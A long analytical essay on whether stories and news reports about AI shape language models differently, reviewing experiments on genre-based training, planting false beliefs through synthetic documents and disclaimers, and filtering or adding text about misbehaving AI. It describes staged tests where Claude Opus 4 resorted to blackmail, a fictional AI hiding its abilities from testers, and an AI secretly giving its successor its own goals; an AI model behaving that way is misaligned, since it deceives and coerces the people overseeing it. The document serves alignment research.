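In all these cases, the form of a page doesn't determine whether its author is claiming that the events happened. A news article can report a break-in, a simulation that nobody ran or a joke about eating rocks. An official-looking file can describe a real machine or an imaginary one. On most of the web, form and claim match, since people usually mean news reports as true and short stories as invented, so a single label works well enough. When they don't match, a single label can record only one of them, and which one depends on the labeling scheme.

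An obvious remedy is to ask what form each page has and whether its author claimed that the events happened. The table applies both questions to the cases above and to the three sample pages that don't closely resemble any of them.

| Page | Form | Did the author claim that it happened? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone story, first reports | News report | Yes, in a simulation | The simulation never took place |
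| Drone story, corrected | News report | No | The old text may remain further down |
| Blackmail test | News report | Yes, in a test | The test was real, but the engineer was not |
| Hugging Face break-in | News report | Yes | It began as a test |
| *AI 2027* | Essay, then dated narrative | No, the authors predict it | "No" also covers pure invention |
| SCP-079 | Official file | No | The text alone suggests "yes" |
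| *The Onion* on eating rocks | News report | No | The text alone suggests "yes" |
| *Sun-Times* reading list | Recommendations | Yes, the newspaper did | Most of the books do not exist |
| Freight company (page 1) | News report | Yes | Whether the report is true |
| Fan fiction (page 3) | Short story | No | Nothing |
| Opinion column (page 6) | Opinion | Yes for some events | Which events |

Asking two questions about each text improves on the usual categories. The resulting labels separate SCP-079 from real files and *The Onion* from real news, and *AI 2027* no longer has to be either literature or journalism. A classifier might confuse the fan fiction with the Hugging Face reports because they share a subject, but they differ on both questions.

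But a yes-or-no answer to the second question still doesn't separate sample pages 1 and 2, since both are news reports whose authors claim that the events happened. The blackmail test has the same problem. It would help to let annotators choose among "happened in the world", "happened in a staged test", "might happen or is a supposition" and "invented". These answers separate page 1 from page 2, and *AI 2027* from fan fiction. Combining them with X-GENRE's nine labels for form in a single list would take 36 categories. Annotators would probably find two short lists easier, though nobody seems to have tried this on pages about AI.

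However many answers it allows, the question about the author's claim assumes that a page has one main event, and many pages don't. The column argues from two real events, a thought experiment and a scenario. Annotators would have to give it a mixed label or label each event separately, as annotators of event factuality do. Labeling each event is far more work, and annotators could reasonably disagree about how many events a column contains.

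The author may also be hard to identify. The narrator of SCP-079 claims that the computer exists, but the person who wrote the entry makes no such claim. Hamilton told his audience that the simulation had taken place, and the society's summary repeated it. A journalist who wrote "according to a US Air Force colonel" claimed only that Hamilton had told the story. The freelancer, the AI system and the newspaper all contributed to the reading list, and only the newspaper's readers relied on it. A sensible rule would be to ask what the publisher wants readers to believe, but that often requires knowing who the publisher is. A developer would need to give the labelling program the site's name as well as the text, and the program would still mislabel copies on other sites.

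The right label can also change after publication. An annotator who labelled PC Gamer's article on the day it appeared would have chosen "happened in a staged test", but a week later the right label would have been "might happen or is a supposition". The text from the earlier crawl would keep its old label unless somebody relabelled it. The right label for *AI 2027* stays the same, but the clues to it get weaker each year.

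Finally, neither question covers whether a report is true. The first drone reports and the reports of the blackmail test get identical answers under the longer list, as news reports of something that happened in a staged test, but the Air Force never ran the drone simulation. A developer can find this out only from the later corrections, which are separate pages in the crawl or absent from it. The early reports would be labeled correctly, but a model trained on them would still learn about the simulation as if it had happened.

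## Whether models learn differently from stories and from reports

Separating stories from reports is useful to developers mainly if language models learn different things from them. Researchers have tested this for text in general. Some train models on one kind of text at a time and compare the models' exam scores. Others plant a false claim in training documents, mark the documents as false or fictional, and check whether the trained model repeats the claim.

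### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues built their training sets from HPLT v2, using its register labels. They made one set for each of the nine main registers, one each for the subregisters News and Description, and one from pages labelled both How-to and Informational description. They trained a new Llama-type model on each set, with 1.71 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so text from the smaller registers had to be repeated, about five times over for Lyrical. As a baseline, they trained one more model on a random sample of the whole collection.

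The models were then tested on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. These include MMLU, which covers 57 subjects such as anatomy and US politics, and ARC Challenge, which has difficult school science questions. SIQA is about how people behave in social situations, and WinoGrande is about working out who or what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the average score across all nine.

| Training text | Tokens available (billions) | Average score |
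|---|---|---|
| Pages labelled both How-to and Informational description | 70 | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | – | 45.7% |
| Description | 781 | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 416 | 44.7% |
| How-to | 100 | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 545 | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 695 | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 314 | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 32 | 42.2% |
| News | 404 | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 421 | 39.3% |
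| Machine-translated | 306 | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 20 | 35.8% |

The poor result for News was surprising because edited journalism looks like good training text and earlier work on Norwegian had suggested the opposite. The gap is also wider than it looks, because all the models scored between 32% and 35% after only 2 billion tokens. After that, the News model gained 8.5 points, while the model trained on the random sample gained 11.6.

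Opinion did nearly as well as the random sample. Adding it to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best score in the study. Adding Narrative as well lowered the average slightly, to 47.2%. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each set, so differences of half a point could be chance, but the four-point gap between News and the random sample probably isn't.

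The Narrative model did well on social situations (SIQA) and pronouns (WinoGrande) but scored barely better than guessing on ARC Challenge. Its social strength is modest, because SIQA scores hardly moved for any model. The largest gains during training, including Narrative's, were about three points. The News model trailed Narrative on every test except MMLU and ARC Challenge, which suggests that the social strength comes from blogs and other narratives outside the news.

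Short stories may have contributed to it as well, but this experiment can't isolate their effect, because the Narrative label mixes them with much larger classes such as news. Lyrical was the only literary register with its own model, and its last place means little because none of the nine tests involves poetry.

Wettig and colleagues changed the mix of formats instead of isolating one, using models with 1 billion parameters trained on 29 billion tokens. When they raised the share of formats they predicted would help on two of the tests, the average over nine similar tests rose from 51.6% to 53.4%. The score on SIQA fell from 49.9% to 47.4%, so a mixture that improves one ability can weaken another.

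*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) tests more directly what fiction alone adds, by comparing two BERT models, each trained on 2 billion words. Fiction made the model better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. Some of what a model learns from fiction therefore carries over to non-fiction, at least for vocabulary.

None of these scores shows which events a model treats as real. Training on love stories could raise a model's SIQA score whether or not the model treats the characters as real people. The tests also record only which answer a model picks, so they can't show how it would behave when carrying out a task.

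### Confinement and carry-over

Suppose a developer trains a model on a crime novel that puts a chapel under the main railway station in Oslo. One possible result is confinement, where the model learns the chapel as part of the novel and could discuss the plot but would not send a tourist to look for the chapel. Another is carry-over, where the model treats the chapel as a real place in Oslo.

Pretraining allows either outcome. The training program penalises the model by

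$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $w_t$ after the tokens before it. The earlier tokens include the signs that the text is a novel. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by making the chapel more probable only after text of this sort, or by making it more probable wherever the station comes up. Both reduce the penalty on the novel by the same amount.

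A model needs other text to separate the novel's invented chapel from the facts about the station. Many guidebooks describe the station without a chapel, so a model that carries the chapel over from the novel is penalized when it trains on them. If the novel had invented the station as well, no guidebook would contradict it.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also learn from experience that some kinds of source are often wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced many of the names with random strings. Short "definitions" stated which string stood for whom, for example that xyz was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags,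 also random strings.

In the first stage of fine-tuning, the questions and answers agreed with every definition that carried one tag and contradicted every definition that carried the other. If a reliable definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The second stage contained only new definitions of new people, with the same two tags but no questions and answers to confirm or contradict them.

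Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The team calls this effect implicit meta-learning: ordinary training changes how much a model later learns from a particular kind of text. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

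The model apparently learned less from the unreliable source and did not store which source each claim came from. The team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recover which tag a definition had carried, but the classifier did no better than chance in the main set-up.

The effect is also fragile. It disappeared when the famous name did not come last in the definition. On one direct test, new definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, which the team could not explain. When plain English "is" and "is not" replaced the random tags in a further experiment, the model named the right person more often after "is", but the wording made no difference on questions about a person's attributes, such as where they had lived.

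Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents. The model became better at answering questions about those documents. Documents counted as useful if the training data had many documents on the same subject, so the result concerns how well a model remembers a source, not whether it distrusts one.

Signs of reliability that people would notice may have no such effect on models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used sets of synthetic documents to plant false claims in a much larger model. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or left out. The model took up the claims equally well in all three cases. When everyday language replaced technical language, the model took up the claims less strongly on some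 tests, but this change also made the documents more generic.

The two findings are compatible. In the Pythia experiment, hundreds of contradicted definitions taught the model that one tag went with wrong answers. In the synthetic documents, every source, credible or not, supported the same claim, so the model had no reason to associate an obscure institution with error. Stories on the web contradict other text in places, as the Oslo novel would, and this might teach a model to absorb less from anything that reads like a story. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and they suggest trying real training data next.

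### Documents marked as false

A more direct method is to label the document itself as false. Slocum and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model already trained to hold conversations. They fine-tuned it on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, in formats such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

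One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model had absorbed the claim, the team asked it to write code for an oven controller and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, argued with it, and examined its internal activations. Researchers in this field say that a model "believes" a claim when it does well on such tests.

The model adopted most of the claims when the documents had no warnings. The team then put a notice at the top of every document. One version was a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

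These notices weakened models' belief in only the most absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimer and easily recognised that the text was false. Most events in realistic fiction are also plausible, so a disclaimer at the top of a short story would probably have little effect in training.

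Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got a similar result with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Some of the training documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Long notices before and after each document said this was false, for example "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end". The table shows the share of answers that resisted the planted claims for four sets of documents.

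| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without notices, through Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The notices made no consistent difference. On average, the model resisted 9% of the time with notices and 15% without. The 30% for Dentist is uncertain by 20 points either way. For Novelists and Mixed, training lasted only 20 steps, and the model still accepted nearly everything.

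Penman suggests that the notice may contain too few tokens to outweigh the document. Another possible explanation, based on the formula for the penalty, is that the model received no penalty for applying the claim outside the marked documents, because nothing else in the fine-tuning data mentioned Sheeran's sporting career.

The table's last row comes from Penman's remedy, Goggles, a small add-on network that changes the gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter moves during training. Penman trained it so that a model fine-tuned through it answers like a model whose prompt says the documents are fictional. Goggles then worked on unseen documents that carried no notices. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn a text's contents as fiction, although ordinary fine-tuning does not make it do so. Someone still has to choose which documents go through Goggles, and the model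 would presumably learn a true report as fiction if it were sent through by mistake.

The failure may extend beyond claims to behaviour. Penman cites an experiment in which Mayne and colleagues, who devised the Sheeran documents, fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden. The model adopted the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same demonstrations without the label.

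### Pretending, and learning from a marker

Slocum and colleagues found one arrangement that prevented carry-over. They turned the training text into conversations and began each with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible claims. The same instruction worked much less well at the top of a document, where it stopped the absurd claims and weakened others on one of the harder tests.

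The team suggests that training then changes whatever the model uses for role play and leaves its ordinary answers alone, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a story in a web crawl is closer to the setup that failed, because it is a document and nobody has told the model to play a part.

A marker may work better if it accompanies many different claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to accept any fact placed in a tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact. They then gave the model new false facts in the same tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

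Sutradhar and Roger were trying to make a model more credulous, but they also measured a side effect on its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They asked their models whether each item in a list was real or fictional. The list included 24 real things, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up, such as the Ondari River. Fine-tuning in the usual way, on untagged documents about one false fact, damaged this ability, while the model trained with tags kept most of it.

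The tag may have let the model attribute each false document to its context, which would be a form of confinement. Slocum and colleagues' notices accompanied one claim 40,000 times, so the model had no chance to learn a general rule about them. The comparison is confounded, though, because the tagged training also included ordinary requests, answered as the original model would have answered them. These may have preserved the model's ability to tell what is real even without the tag.

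### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The table sets out how the experiments on marked text differ in size and method.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training text | Marker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | 2.8 billion | Short definitions | Tag that had gone with wrong answers | Weaker uptake, so some confinement |
| Slocum and colleagues, notices | 70 billion | Documents about one claim | Statement that the text is false | Carry-over, except for absurd claims |
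| Slocum and colleagues, pretending | 70 billion | Conversations about one claim | Instruction to pretend | Confinement |
| Penman | 8 billion | Documents | Notices before and after the text | Carry-over |
| Sutradhar and Roger | 8 billion | Documents about thousands of claims | Tag stating the claim | Probably some confinement |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since notices failed in models of both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues also planted claims, without notices, in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from several families, and the larger models adopted them at least as readily as the smaller ones. All of these models are well behind the current best, which nobody has tested in this way.

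A more important limit is that every experiment in the table used fine-tuning. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a claim typically took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A novel seldom repeats a claim that much. In pretraining, the Oslo chapel might appear in one book and a few reviews among billions of other pages, and the model might not retain it.

The Hogwarts test provides some evidence of confinement from pretraining. Qwen3-8B could tell famous fictional things from real ones before Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned it. Its pretraining data surely included much text in which Hogwarts is a working school. But the web also contains encyclopedia entries, film reviews and fan discussions that treat Hogwarts as an invention, and these probably taught the model that it is fictional. An obscure piece of fan fiction has no such commentary.

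Names are also the easiest case. A model can classify Hogwarts as fictional and still learn from school stories an exaggerated idea of how often boarding-school pupils break rules at night. No reference work corrects such an impression, and it may come from thousands of consistent stories, which is closer to the conditions under which models absorbed planted claims. The experiments with planted claims don't measure these impressions, because each tests particular facts.

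The largest gap in the marked-text experiments is that none compared a claim in a short story with the same claim in a news report. Their documents were mostly imitations of factual writing with a warning attached. A direct comparison would take a set of invented events, each written up as both a story and a report. One model would train on reports of the first half of the events and stories about the second half, and another model on the reverse. If both models then treated events from the reports as real more often than events from the stories, the form must be the cause, because every event appeared in both forms across the two models.

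Much of the material for such a test exists. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA* to study how models memorise facts. It contains documents that resemble web pages and describe invented events, with questions and answers about each event. Because the events are invented, a model that answers the questions correctly must have learned the answers from those documents. A researcher would still have to write the short stories.

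## What experiments on AI text show, and what sorting by genre could change

The experiments on marked text tested whether a model repeats a planted claim. Self-fulfilling misalignment is about behaviour, so testing it requires changing how AI systems behave in the training text and then measuring how the trained model behaves.

### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then went through midtraining, a shorter stage of 50 billion tokens with better text and practice at multiple-choice questions. The models differed in the text about AI that they received:

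- The unfiltered model trained on the web text as it was.
- The filtered model trained on the same collection after the team had removed most pages about AI.
- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems that behave well.

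The team used a blocklist to remove any page that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed pages that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. The team replaced the removed text with randomly chosen repeats of the remaining pages, so the filtered model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

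The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and gives the model two possible actions, an aligned one that is roughly what its developers would want and a misaligned one that would bring the AI more power, secrecy or security. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts about AI safety. In *AI 2027*, for instance, a system called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In the matching question, the model chooses between giving its successor the developers' goals and secretly giving it the model's own goals.

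Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, podcasts and the full text of *AI 2027*, and 1,503 came from a textbook. The invented documents covered only situations from the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether an effect carries over to situations the documents did not describe.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, in which developers train a model to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In those tests, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

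| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Alignment | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate on the article questions from 45% to 31%. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised it to 51% but made no difference on the textbook questions. Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, cutting the rate to 9%. That effect carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training.

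After post-training, the misalignment model oddly ended up below both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model that has seen a lot of it early on. Timing seems to matter, since copies that received such documents only during midtraining, or in a further billion tokens after it, ended at 42% and 43% on the article questions, above the unfiltered model's 34%. In a web crawl, pages about misbehaving AI are spread throughout pretraining, as the documents were for the misalignment model. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that more such pages would harm a model that later goes through post-training, although removing the naturally occurring ones did help a little.

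Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and their error bars reflect only changes in the wording and order of the questions, so a gap of five or six points could be luck. The questions are also easy by current standards, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. The benefit was also limited, because all four models, including the alignment model, became misaligned more broadly when the team fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

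### What the design leaves open about genre

The blocklist selected pages by subject, so it removed stories, news, essays and research together. Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch all 230 relevant pages in a sample they had labelled, and accepted that it would wrongly remove many others. It removed a news article about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the Pentagon's use of AI, and a podcast transcript that advertised a free networking course and happened to mention a "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. The team says such a list is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model.

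Removing any of these kinds of page could therefore have caused the fall from 45% to 31%. The fall may also have happened because the filtered model had learned less. On a separate personality test, its answers were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's, and Tice and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned well how an AI system should behave.

The invented documents also mixed genres. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of them as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and summaries of films. Every model trained on these documents got the full mix, so the results don't show whether the news articles or the science fiction had more effect.

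The labels for these types are also misleading. The instructions required every document to explain why the AI took one action and rejected the other, so the fiction reads much like the textbooks. In one passage from a "science fiction thriller", an AI called Nysa hides its abilities from its testers, and most of the passage is about the reasons for doing so. The news articles are invented too. One is datelined "San Francisco, July 2025" and reports on a laboratory that appears to be invented. The experiment can't show whether true and invented reports have different effects, because it added no true ones.

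In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report the closest thing to a genre comparison. They tried two sets of stories in midtraining in place of the mixed documents. One was out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a made-up word new to the model. Both sets did much worse than the mixed documents.

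Genre is only one of several possible reasons. The rewritten books average nearly 170,000 tokens and the other stories about 12,000, while the mixed documents average about 740. Most of a long story is plot and scenery, and many passages may not mention the AI. The mixed documents also described the same kinds of situation as the test questions, and the stories mostly did not.

The comparison proposed in the previous section, with each event written up as both a story and a report, would also work for studying behaviour and would be fairly cheap. Even 500 million tokens of invented documents at the end of base training changed the models a great deal, and generating a billion tokens cost Tice and colleagues about $500. The two versions of each event would have to match in length and in what the AI does.

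### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. OpenAI left out safety training, which might have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

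The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but with smaller gaps, which narrowed further on the textbook questions. On seven conversational tests, which covered deception, blackmail and other behaviour, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and the models trained on either kind scored at least as well as the one trained on neither. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did best on a test of difficult trade-offs, while the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best on blackmail. The three models had about the same average score on tests that involved carrying out tasks with tools.

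OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might make alignment questions more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. If so, removing stories about dangerous AI would lose that benefit. There is little evidence for this, and OpenAI concedes that 340 million tokens may have been too few to change the model's behaviour.

The study does not show whether genre matters, because it used the same mixture of genres. OpenAI calls the whole set "fictional scenarios", including the research papers and news articles. The events are fictional, but that label would not help a classifier that sorts documents by form.

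### Stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic has the best evidence that stories in particular can change a model's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude Opus 4 and similar models resorted to blackmail in the staged tests described earlier. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives two possible explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or it might have come from pretraining and post-training had failed to discourage it.

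The company now favours the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations without tools. In a test where it controlled a company's email, the model probably relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic situation. In one version of the tests, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

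Kutasov and colleagues think that the model learned these expectations mostly from science fiction. To change them, the team had a pretrained model write stories about superintelligent AI that follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how Claude should think and act. The stories were clearly fictional, and the team did not design them around blackmail or the other tests. A model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on a general set of conversations, misbehaved significantly less in the staged tests than one trained only on the conversations.

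A later experiment added about 12,000 stories to documents about the constitution. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and they narrated the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. With a large set of documents that emphasised such stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

This is carry-over from fiction, as described in the previous section, but of behaviour rather than facts. A model can apparently learn how an AI should act from text that is clearly fiction. But the team did not test news reports of the same events, which might have worked as well or better. They are also unsure what the stories need to contain, and say that any stories with a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

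The experiment doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the new stories might have helped whatever the cause was. Testing whether science fiction was the cause would require pretraining a model on the same data without the science fiction.

Public accounts differ on which genre was responsible for Claude's blackmail threats. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes the company's statement that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include essays and news. The headline of Thubron (2026), *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, mentions only stories. Thubron also reports Elon Musk's joking reply, "So it was Yud's fault?", which refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned that superintelligence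 could wipe out humanity. A genre classifier would label most such warnings as opinion. Anthropic's experiments do not show which of these kinds of text was responsible.

### The dispute over whether the effect matters

Some people have told the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that publishing such scenarios could bring about the behaviour they describe. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies mainly that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. Claude 4, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. The group also expected training on hard problems to grow from 1–10% of computing to about half by 2026, which would further reduce the influence of web text.

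The AI Futures Project bases its empirical case on a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Fake documents claiming that Claude often cheats on its training tasks made a model more likely to cheat, but every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour removed most of the effect. The group adds that a single scenario is "a drop in the ocean". If the effect turned out to be serious, developers could leave such text out of the training data or add a million stories about well-behaved AI.

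One reader made a good objection to the claim that post-training settles the matter. Post-training can't cover every situation, and in one unlike anything it covered, a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues reached the same conclusion about blackmail, which Claude Opus 4 chose in up to 96% of test runs.

But Anthropic's work also supports the AI Futures Project in one respect, since better post-training repaired much of the damage. Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as training on a set 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests. OpenAI similarly found that reasoning training removed most of the difference between its models. Tice and colleagues found a difference that remained after post-training, but their post-training did not include reinforcement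 learning.

The argument about a single scenario is sound. If each scenario runs to 4,000 tokens, it would take nearly 1.4 million of them to match the volume of invented documents in the misalignment model's training data, and those documents raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points before post-training. An author deciding whether to publish one scenario can reasonably ignore so small an effect. A developer has to consider the combined effect of all such pages, because a filter applies to all of them at once. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, is concerned with this larger body of text, the thousands of frightening stories, novels and film scripts about AI that models have already trained on.

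### Four uses for genre labels

Suppose a developer uses search terms to find 1,000 pages about AI, then runs a genre classifier over them. The numbers in the table are invented. The classifier recognises 80% of the fictional stories, but because of topic shift it also labels 10% of the reports of real incidents as fiction, compared with 1% of other news about AI.

| Kind of page, according to people | Pages | Labelled fiction | Labelled news | Labelled opinion | Labelled other |
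|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 50 | 40 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Reports of real incidents | 50 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Reports of staged tests | 50 | 3 | 35 | 2 | 10 |
| Other news about AI | 200 | 2 | 180 | 8 | 10 |
| Essays, columns and speculation | 250 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Tutorials, papers, product pages and the rest | 400 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 364 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 289 | 238 | 409 |

Suppose also that 250 of the pages describe an AI that misbehaves: 30 of the stories, all 100 reports of incidents and tests, and 120 of the essays. The next table shows what four policies would do, assuming the classifier makes mistakes on these pages as often as on other pages of the same kind.

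| Policy | Pages used | Stories | Reports of real incidents | Pages with a misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Remove pages labelled fiction | 936 | 10 | 45 | 213 |
| Remove all pages except those labelled news | 289 | 2 | 40 | 86 |
| Put a genre tag on every page | 1,000 | 50, with 40 tagged fiction | 50, with 5 tagged fiction | 250 |
| Use pages labelled news twice | 1,289 | 52 | 90 | 336 |

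Removing fiction would remove only 15% of the pages with a misbehaving AI, because most of those pages are essays and reports. The gain depends on how much more a story influences a model than an essay does, which nobody has measured. In this example, a story would need about 11 times the influence of any other page for removing fiction to halve the pages' total influence. Tice and colleagues' filter, which removed pages of every genre, lowered misaligned choices by 14 points before post-training and 6 after it, so removing stories alone would probably achieve less.

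The classifier would also delete 24 pages that are not stories, including 8 reports of incidents and tests. In about 16 of the 40 deleted stories, the AI would do nothing wrong, and Anthropic has been paying to generate stories of that kind. A developer could keep these stories by adding a second classifier that judges how the AI behaves, but it would also make mistakes.

Keeping the incident reports while removing everything else about AI would be much more drastic. This combines a blocklist like Tice and colleagues' with an exemption for news, and it would remove about two thirds of the pages with a misbehaving AI. The training data would still cover 40 of the 50 real incidents, but it would lose 388 of the 400 tutorials, papers and similar pages, and 230 of the 250 essays. That would leave little about how AI systems work or why people worry about them. Tice and colleagues' filtered model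 scored only a point lower than the unfiltered one on average across seven standard tests, but those tests cover general knowledge and skills, not knowledge of AI.

The exemption would also miss reports that do not appear in the news. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The blocklist would exclude this page because it contains the company's name. WebOrganizer would probably label it News (Org.), so exempting only News Article would not keep it. Exempting both formats would keep it, but would also keep many product announcements.

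Tagging places a marker such as "fiction" or "news" before each page and keeps the text, so no knowledge is lost. OpenAI mentions similar markers, along with paraphrasing, as ways to make undesirable text useful in training. In the experiments on marked text, markers seemed to work better when they accompanied many different claims, as genre tags on a crawl would. But nobody has published a test of markers on stories and reports about AI.

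The more the tags help a model, the more harm tagging errors do. Errors do no harm if the model ignores the tags, but if it learns to treat tagged fiction as invented, it will also treat five real incidents as invented and two stories as news. A developer could limit this by tagging only pages with a very high or very low score for fiction. Doubtful pages, such as the dated scenario, would then have no tag, which is better than a wrong one.

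The fourth policy is to change the mixture of genres, for example by using the news pages twice. This would raise the number of incident reports from 50 to 90, counting repeats, but about 12% of the repeated pages would not be news. The share of pages with a misbehaving AI would rise only from 25% to 26%, because news about AI also contains plenty of misbehaviour. Shifting from one genre to another can therefore leave the collection's portrayal of AI much the same.

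Tice and colleagues changed the portrayal of AI by adding documents about well-behaved AI. Models then made misaligned choices on 4% of the article questions when the original text was filtered and 9% when it was not. After post-training, the rates were nearly equal, at 7% with filtering and 9% without. A developer could therefore keep all 1,000 pages and add new ones, which would avoid classifier errors. Adding the documents lowered the average score on the seven standard tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

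Genre still matters when choosing which training documents to write. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents resembling blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts were among the best for teaching a model the constitution, and that stories improved its behaviour further. Invented news carries an extra risk because a model may come to believe that the companies and events it describes are real. Kutasov and colleagues told their generator to leave out dates, authors' names and facts about the world, which is much easier in a story than in a news report.
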